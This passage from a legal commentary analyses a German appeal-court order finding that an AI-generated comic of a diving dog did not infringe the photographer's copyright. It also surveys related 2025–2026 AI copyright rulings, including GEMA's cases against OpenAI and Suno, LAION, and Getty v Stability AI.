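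Oddly, a broad reading of section 72 would also let the owner of a thoughtless snapshot stop drawings that the author of a carefully composed photograph has to tolerate. Photographers would switch to section 72 whenever their copyright claim failed, and the freedom of the motif would mean little in practice. German courts will therefore probably find that section 72 is infringed only if the recorded image itself reappears. EU law lets member states decide whether to protect uncreative photographs at all, so German courts have to work this out themselves, and *Mio/konektra* doesn't settle it.

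### What a contract could have forbidden

The dog school operator had worked with the photographer, and a contract can prohibit things that copyright allows. If he had promised not to put her files into generative AI, she could prove a breach by showing that he uploaded the photograph, without having to show that the comic copied her framing or light.

Shkurka advises photographers to address AI reuse of delivered pictures expressly in contracts and licences, because the general law will not necessarily fill the gap, and PhotoWorkout gives similar advice. A useful clause would separate the upload from the publication of the result. It could read like this:

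> The client may not upload the delivered files to generative AI systems or have others do so, and may not publish pictures generated from them, whatever their style. The client will delete the files when the cooperation ends.

With a contractual penalty for each breach, the photographer would not have to prove her loss. The clause could also exclude data mining under the general mining exception, but not under the research exception, which EU law protects against contrary contract terms.

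Courts can strike down standard terms that surprise the other side or put it at an unreasonable disadvantage, so a clause banning a dog school from ever publishing pictures of a diving dog would be at risk. A contract also binds only the people who made it, so the photographer could not enforce the clause against a rival dog school that copied the comic from the website.

Without an express clause, she would have to rely on the purpose of the cooperation. Under section 31(5) of the Copyright Act, a licence that does not list the permitted uses covers only those that the contract's purpose requires. If she had supplied the photograph to advertise joint courses, for example, he could hardly claim permission to use it as an AI template after the cooperation ended. This rule would help her mainly with the upload, because it limits what she licensed but doesn't forbid him to publish a picture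 that needs no licence.

She might argue that a former partner must not exploit files against the interests of the person who entrusted them. German contract law recognises duties of consideration, some of which continue after a contract ends. But a judge would have to infer a ban on AI use from the circumstances, which is much less certain than applying an explicit clause.

### Unfair competition

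German unfair competition law generally allows people to imitate anything that no special right protects. Section 4 of the Act against Unfair Competition (Gesetz gegen den unlauteren Wettbewerb) makes an exception for distinctive goods or services if a competitor offers imitations under unfair circumstances, such as when the competitor misleads buyers about the origin, exploits the original's reputation, or dishonestly obtained the knowledge or documents for the imitation.

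Dishonesty is the element that best fits a claim against a former partner. Courts can treat abusing material received in confidence as dishonest even if its owner handed it over willingly. If the photographer gave him unpublished files for a joint project, she could argue that he betrayed her trust. That argument is weaker if the same picture was on her public website.

Her main problem is that she sells pictures, while he apparently used his to advertise dog training, so he was not offering her customers an imitation of her product. If he had sold the comic on mugs or posters, they would have competed more directly, though few buyers would have mistaken a flat cartoon with huge paws for one of her portraits.

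There is little case law on AI imitations to help the photographer. In June 2026, LG Berlin II (2026) refused an interim injunction to a perfume company that had relied on trade mark and unfair competition law against AI-generated content about imitation fragrances. The company belongs to a group with established brands, which the photographer does not have, so the ruling is little guide to her chances. A claim of this kind looks like her weakest.

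### Why the case ended in Düsseldorf

The Düsseldorf ruling is an order on an immediate complaint (sofortige Beschwerde), the remedy against a court's refusal to issue an injunction without a hearing. The Code of Civil Procedure (Zivilprozessordnung) bars taking the ruling to the Federal Court of Justice, and the bar applies whether the appeal court decides by judgment or by order. Either side can still have the dispute decided in a main action.

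Despite the interim order, the photographer could still seek the same ban on the comic picture in a main action, which would start again at a Regional Court. She could add claims over the upload and any breach of contract. The judges could hear witnesses and appoint an expert. The photographer could explain how she had staged and lit the scene, and the defendant could still produce his prompts. The judges might also compare the pictures differently. After an appeal, the case could reach the Federal Court of Justice. That court would normally have to ask the EU Court of Justice about any unclear point of EU law that mattered to the outcome, such as who has to recognise the copied elements.

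Another interim application would probably come too late. Beckmann (2026), in *OLG Schleswig-Holstein*, reports an August 2026 ruling against a consumer association that wanted to stop AI training with user data. The court saw no urgency because the association had known of the plan for weeks and waited another month after the training began. The photographer has known about the upload since at least the first proceedings. She has more time for an ordinary lawsuit, because copyright claims generally expire three years after the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the infringement. Even if she discovered the picture in 2025, she has until at least the end of 2028.

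Shkurka calls the order persuasive rather than binding, and even the Düsseldorf Regional Court could formally depart from it in a later case. It probably won't, since the same appeal judges might review its decision. But a photographer can often avoid Düsseldorf, because German law generally lets her sue a business for online infringement wherever its website is accessible. She could choose Hamburg or Munich, where judges would have to apply the same EU test but could disagree about what counts as a creative element of a photograph.

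No main action is publicly known. In a comment of 2 September 2026, five months after the order, Shkurka writes that the photographer ultimately lost the dispute.

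## Reactions and later rulings up to December 2026

Few photographers heard of the order before late July 2026, nearly four months after the court issued it. The lawyers who commented mostly explained or praised the reasoning, while the photography press worried about the result. Some coverage misled readers about what the judges had allowed and how German courts treat generative AI in general.

### The lawyers

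The German IT lawyer Jens Ferner welcomed the decision. According to heise online, he called it "the most precise higher court doctrine to date" on photographs used as input for generative AI. He also liked that the judges had built on the latest rulings of the EU Court of Justice.

His praise fits the judges' comparison of the two pictures, in which they went through the photographer's choices one by one. It fits the upload less well, because they did not rule on it. The case also did little to test the new method. The dog school operator would probably have won under the old test too, because a flat cartoon of a whole dog and a blurred close-up of a dog's head make different overall impressions.

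Duhanic wrote in her 15 July article that using AI to imitate a professional photograph does not infringe copyright if the AI adopts only the motif and not the photographer's "specific, creative technical execution". Similarly, heise online wrote that photographers are protected against identical reproduction of their "technical work".

Both phrases could mislead photographers, because copyright protects creative choices rather than technique itself. A perfectly executed standard shot may have less protection than one in which the photographer deliberately let the dog's body blur.

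PhotoWorkout lists among its sources *When Can AI-Generated Content Be Protected*, a note on three German rulings by the law firm Bird & Bird. The title concerns the other half of the decision, whether AI output can be a copyright work, which matters less to photographers than to companies that use AI for their advertising.

It is too early to say whether other courts will follow the Düsseldorf ruling. Taylor Wessing's tracker of European AI cases, in a version from before the end of July, listed no later ruling that relied on it.

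### The photography press

Digital Camera World covered the case on 23 July with a headline about "AI slop". *Dog Photographer Loses Copyright Case Over AI Comic Version of Her Image* (Schonauer, 2026) reports that PetaPixel, an American photography news site, called it a landmark case for Germany. However, the ruling is an interim order that other courts need not follow.

Digital Camera World's writer concedes that artists often work from reference pictures they don't own, but he complains that copyright law is older than generative AI and that AI leaves no "paper trail". He argues that everyone can trace a cover song back to the original.

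The dog school operator's prompts and his account with the AI service probably did provide a trail in this case. The judges asked him to explain his prompts, and he did not. The only consequence was that the comic was not recognised as his own work, which he may never have cared about, and he could go on publishing it. A user who merely wants to show a picture has little reason to reveal how he made it. The writer therefore has a point about transparency, although a full record of the prompts would not have changed the fact that the comic did not reproduce the photographer's framing or light.

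PhotoWorkout worries that a photograph can be "laundered" through AI into a picture that belongs to nobody. The comparison is only partly right, because a money launderer keeps the money, whereas the dog school operator's picture kept nothing from the photograph that copyright protects. The worry is more justified for the commercial value of the photographer's idea, which he got without paying her, but he could also have done that by hiring an illustrator.

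PhotoWorkout also connects the ruling with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has required more openness about AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. These rules would have helped the photographer very little. A mark shows that software made the picture but does not identify the photograph someone uploaded. The Act also requires disclosure of deepfakes, but a cartoon dog with huge paws would not qualify because it could not pass for an authentic picture.

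PhotoWorkout and Shkurka advise photographers to keep their RAW files, the unprocessed data from the camera, and to attach provenance records to their pictures. These help if someone disputes who took a photograph or when. None of the reports suggests such a dispute in Düsseldorf. The photographer lost because her choices did not reappear in the other picture, so better proof that she had made them would not have helped her.

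### "AI can freely copy my work"

Fstoppers warns its readers against drawing this conclusion from the case, but two headlines could lead readers to it. heise online's English headline includes the phrase "why copying is allowed", although the article says that only the motif is free. The Decoder accurately reports that turning a photograph into a comic with AI does not "automatically" infringe, but its headline omits that word.

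PhotoWorkout goes further, saying that a business could lawfully feed a professional's photograph into an AI tool. But reports of what the photographer asked for suggest that the judges ruled only on the finished picture.

The ruling does not help someone who publishes the photograph itself. An American puppy seller recently tried to defend such a copy by arguing that AI could have created something similar. The company had put a whole photograph by the commercial photographer Nick Vedros, unchanged and uncredited, above a blog article on overweight dogs. It shows a dog with its front paws on a scale while a cat looks on. A federal judge rejected the argument, according to Reed Smith's *This Is Not the Defense You're Looking For*. Goldman, who thinks the parties should have settled, notes that the dispute was about 43 views.

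The argument would also fail in Germany, where copyright protects Vedros's photograph of a dog on a scale but not the motif itself.

Fstoppers compares the dog case with LAION, the Hamburg dispute over a training dataset, and wrongly concludes that German courts have so far refused to extend copyright to either training or AI output that borrows only a subject. PhotoWorkout similarly sees a German tendency to give generative AI latitude. Neither mentions that GEMA had won against OpenAI eight months earlier, and GEMA won again on 31 July.

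### Song lyrics from ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Rolf Zuckowski's birthday song "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". Users could get the lyrics from ChatGPT with a simple request.

The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025, finding copies of the lyrics in both the language model and the chatbot's answers. A language model is a huge set of numbers that developers adjust during training, with no separate file for each song. According to Morgan Lewis, the judges held that these numbers contain a copy if simple prompts can retrieve the text from them. They inferred that the model contained the lyrics because the answers matched the training texts too closely for the user to have created the words.

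They also refused to apply the exception for data mining. In their view it covers analysing a text but not storing it.

The finding about ChatGPT's answers is the one to compare with the dog case. A lyricist's creative choices lie mostly in the words and their order, and the answers repeated both. Some answers contained mistakes, but the judges found the original elements recognisable in all of them. They ruled three weeks before *Mio/konektra* and would almost certainly have reached the same result after it.

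If ChatGPT had written a new birthday song telling a child how glad everyone is that they were born, it would have used only Zuckowski's theme. That song would be comparable to the comic of the diving dog. The answers GEMA complained about were more like a copy of the photograph with small flaws.

OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the answers. The court disagreed because OpenAI ran the models and had trained them on the lyrics, and the prompts had been simple. It accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an infringing answer. That could matter for image-to-image tools, where the user supplies the protected picture. If such a tool returned a close copy of an upload, its provider would have a better argument than OpenAI had. The dog school operator could not have shifted responsibility this way, since he had put the picture on his own website.

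OpenAI's appeal was pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court in June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis.

### Six songs from Suno

Suno, an American company, offers a service that turns a few words into a finished song. GEMA sued it over six compositions, and the same chamber of the Munich Regional Court ruled on 31 July 2026.

The judges found four kinds of infringement, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article for a British journalists' union. Suno had copied the songs in the United States to train its model, and the model contained copies of them in Germany. Suno had also made the songs available to the public, both by offering the model and through its output.

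Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by bypassing the site's download restrictions. Because part of the copying had happened in the United States, the judges discussed the US doctrine of fair use for about thirty pages and decided that it did not excuse the company. The judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 file, since both formats discard some of the original data but still contain a copy of the picture or song.

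The output is again the closest parallel to the comic. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright Infringements in Output of Generative AI*, a blog commentary written before the judgment, uses "Daddy Cool" as its example and sets a lead sheet of the original next to one of Suno's version. A lead sheet shows only a song's melody, chords and words, so a reader can compare the two tunes note by note without the singer or the sound.

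A melody can survive a change of voice, instruments and tempo, and a photograph's framing and perspective can survive a comic filter. In both cases, the new style is no defence. Section 23, the German rule on adaptations, explicitly mentions melodies. The dog school operator won because his picture had changed the framing and perspective. Suno would have been in the same position if its software had produced a disco song with a deep male voice and a new melody.

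According to LG München I, the order bars Suno from using five of the compositions in whole or in part, but only the chorus of the sixth. Suno faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. The court also ordered it to disclose its revenues to GEMA so that damages can be set later. As of 7 September, Suno could still appeal, and The Freelance expected it to do so.

The Munich judges contradicted the English High Court on whether a model contains copies. In November 2025 the High Court had ruled largely against the picture agency Getty Images in its case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, holding that a model that has never stored copies of the photographs is not an infringing copy.

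Getty had originally complained about the output as well. Taylor Wessing reports that Getty dropped that claim partly because Stability AI had agreed to block certain prompts and partly because it was unclear whether any of the pictures copied a substantial part of a Getty photograph. This suggests that photographers will often find it harder than songwriters to prove that a model has reproduced their work. A famous lyric has one standard wording, so it is easy to tell whether a chatbot has repeated it. An image model has usually been trained on thousands of pictures of diving dogs, and it can generate another without reproducing any particular photograph.

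### Lyrics that AI had reworked

In the third dispute, before the Frankfurt Regional Court, the songwriter whose lyrics AI had changed applied for an injunction against people who were using the lyrics. They replied that AI had written the text, so nobody owned it.

Their evidence was an expert's opinion that the storytelling was badly crafted, with inconsistencies and gaps in the logic. The expert took this as a sign that software had produced it, which is a weak inference because people write badly too.

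The court dealt with the question in two steps. Defendants first have to present specific indications that a claimant used AI to create the work. She must then explain in detail how she wrote it and which parts are hers. The songwriter did this with sworn statements, and the court granted the injunction in December 2025. (Morgan Lewis dates the decision to 17 December, Taylor Wessing to 12 December.)

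The court asked the songwriter for the kind of account that the Düsseldorf judges had wanted from the dog school operator, and she won after giving one. But her position was also easier, because she only had to show that she had written the text before the software processed it, while he would have had to show that his own decisions had shaped the software's output.

According to Taylor Wessing, her copyright covers a version reworked by AI as long as the original text and its protectable parts remain sufficiently identifiable. The Düsseldorf judges considered nearly the same question about a photograph and found that its protected parts no longer appeared in the AI picture.

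The case therefore supports photographers whose pictures remain recognisable after an AI edit. It is less secure than the two GEMA judgments because it comes from interim proceedings and an appeal was still pending in June 2026.

### Cases still open in December 2026

The next German dispute about pictures may be more useful to illustrators than to photographers. In March 2026 the publisher Penguin Random House sued OpenAI in Munich over *Der kleine Drache Kokosnuss*, a children's book series about a little dragon. The publisher alleges that ChatGPT reproduces the books in recognisable form and generates pictures resembling the original dragon.

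Like Mickey Mouse, the dragon is an invented character, so a victory for the publisher would be compatible with the dog photographer's defeat.

The EU Court of Justice is hearing its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian media company, sued Google because its chatbot had reproduced parts of press articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion in early November. dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) reports that he thinks answers from Google's Gemini can infringe the press publishers' right, while training remains mostly lawful. Schurter's *Urteil zu KI-Chatbots in Europa* (2026) uses the German word for "judgment" in its headline, but the opinion is only advice that the judges are free to reject.

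The press publishers' right rewards investment in journalism and, like the German right in simple photographs under section 72, does not require creativity. If the judges explain how far such a right extends to reworded articles, German courts may, but need not, apply the same reasoning when deciding whether section 72 covers a redrawn photograph.

The LAION case concerns training data, and its outcome will have little bearing on comic versions of photographs. The Hamburg appeal court allowed LAION's download under the data mining exceptions, partly because the picture agency's ban on automated access was not machine-readable. LAION's dataset of nearly six billion entries contains no images, although PhotoWorkout writes that LAION was allowed to share them.

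The Federal Court of Justice heard photographer Robert Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy and said the open question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one description at a time. LAION's lawyer called this a textbook example of data mining. If Kneschke's lawyer is right, a user who uploads a single photograph to an AI tool can hardly rely on the exception either.

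The decision that Zeitgeistish reports for 17 December may not settle the matter, because the judges could first refer questions about the EU directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

### How an American court might see the dog picture

Much of the July coverage addressed American photographers. American courts would probably have allowed the comic too. The closest precedent is *Rentmeester v. Nike*, decided by a federal appeal court in 2018. In 1984 Jacobus Rentmeester had photographed the basketball player Michael Jordan leaping towards a hoop with his legs spread like a ballet dancer's. Nike borrowed the picture and then staged its own, which became the basis of its "Jumpman" logo. The judges assumed that Nike had worked from Rentmeester's photograph but still ruled against him. They held that he could own his way of expressing the pose, including the camera angle, timing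 and shutter speed, but not the idea of the pose. Nike's picture differed in the position of Jordan's limbs, the background and the composition. The dog photographer would have faced the same reasoning, and her picture differs more from the comic than Rentmeester's did from Nike's.

The other American precedent, *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, concerns Andy Warhol, whom Digital Camera World had brought up as a comparison. Warhol made a series of silkscreens from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, and in 2016 his foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for 10,000 dollars. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the purpose of this use weighed against fair use, because Goldsmith also licensed her portraits of Prince to magazines, and that a new style was not enough to justify it. But a defendant needs fair use only if he has copied protected expression, as Warhol's silkscreen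 plainly did. The dog school operator would probably not have needed it for the comic. He might have needed it for the upload, which copied the entire photograph, and *Warhol* could have weakened his defence if the photographer normally sold licences for such uses. He could have answered with older cases in which American courts excused temporary copies because the final product contained nothing protected.
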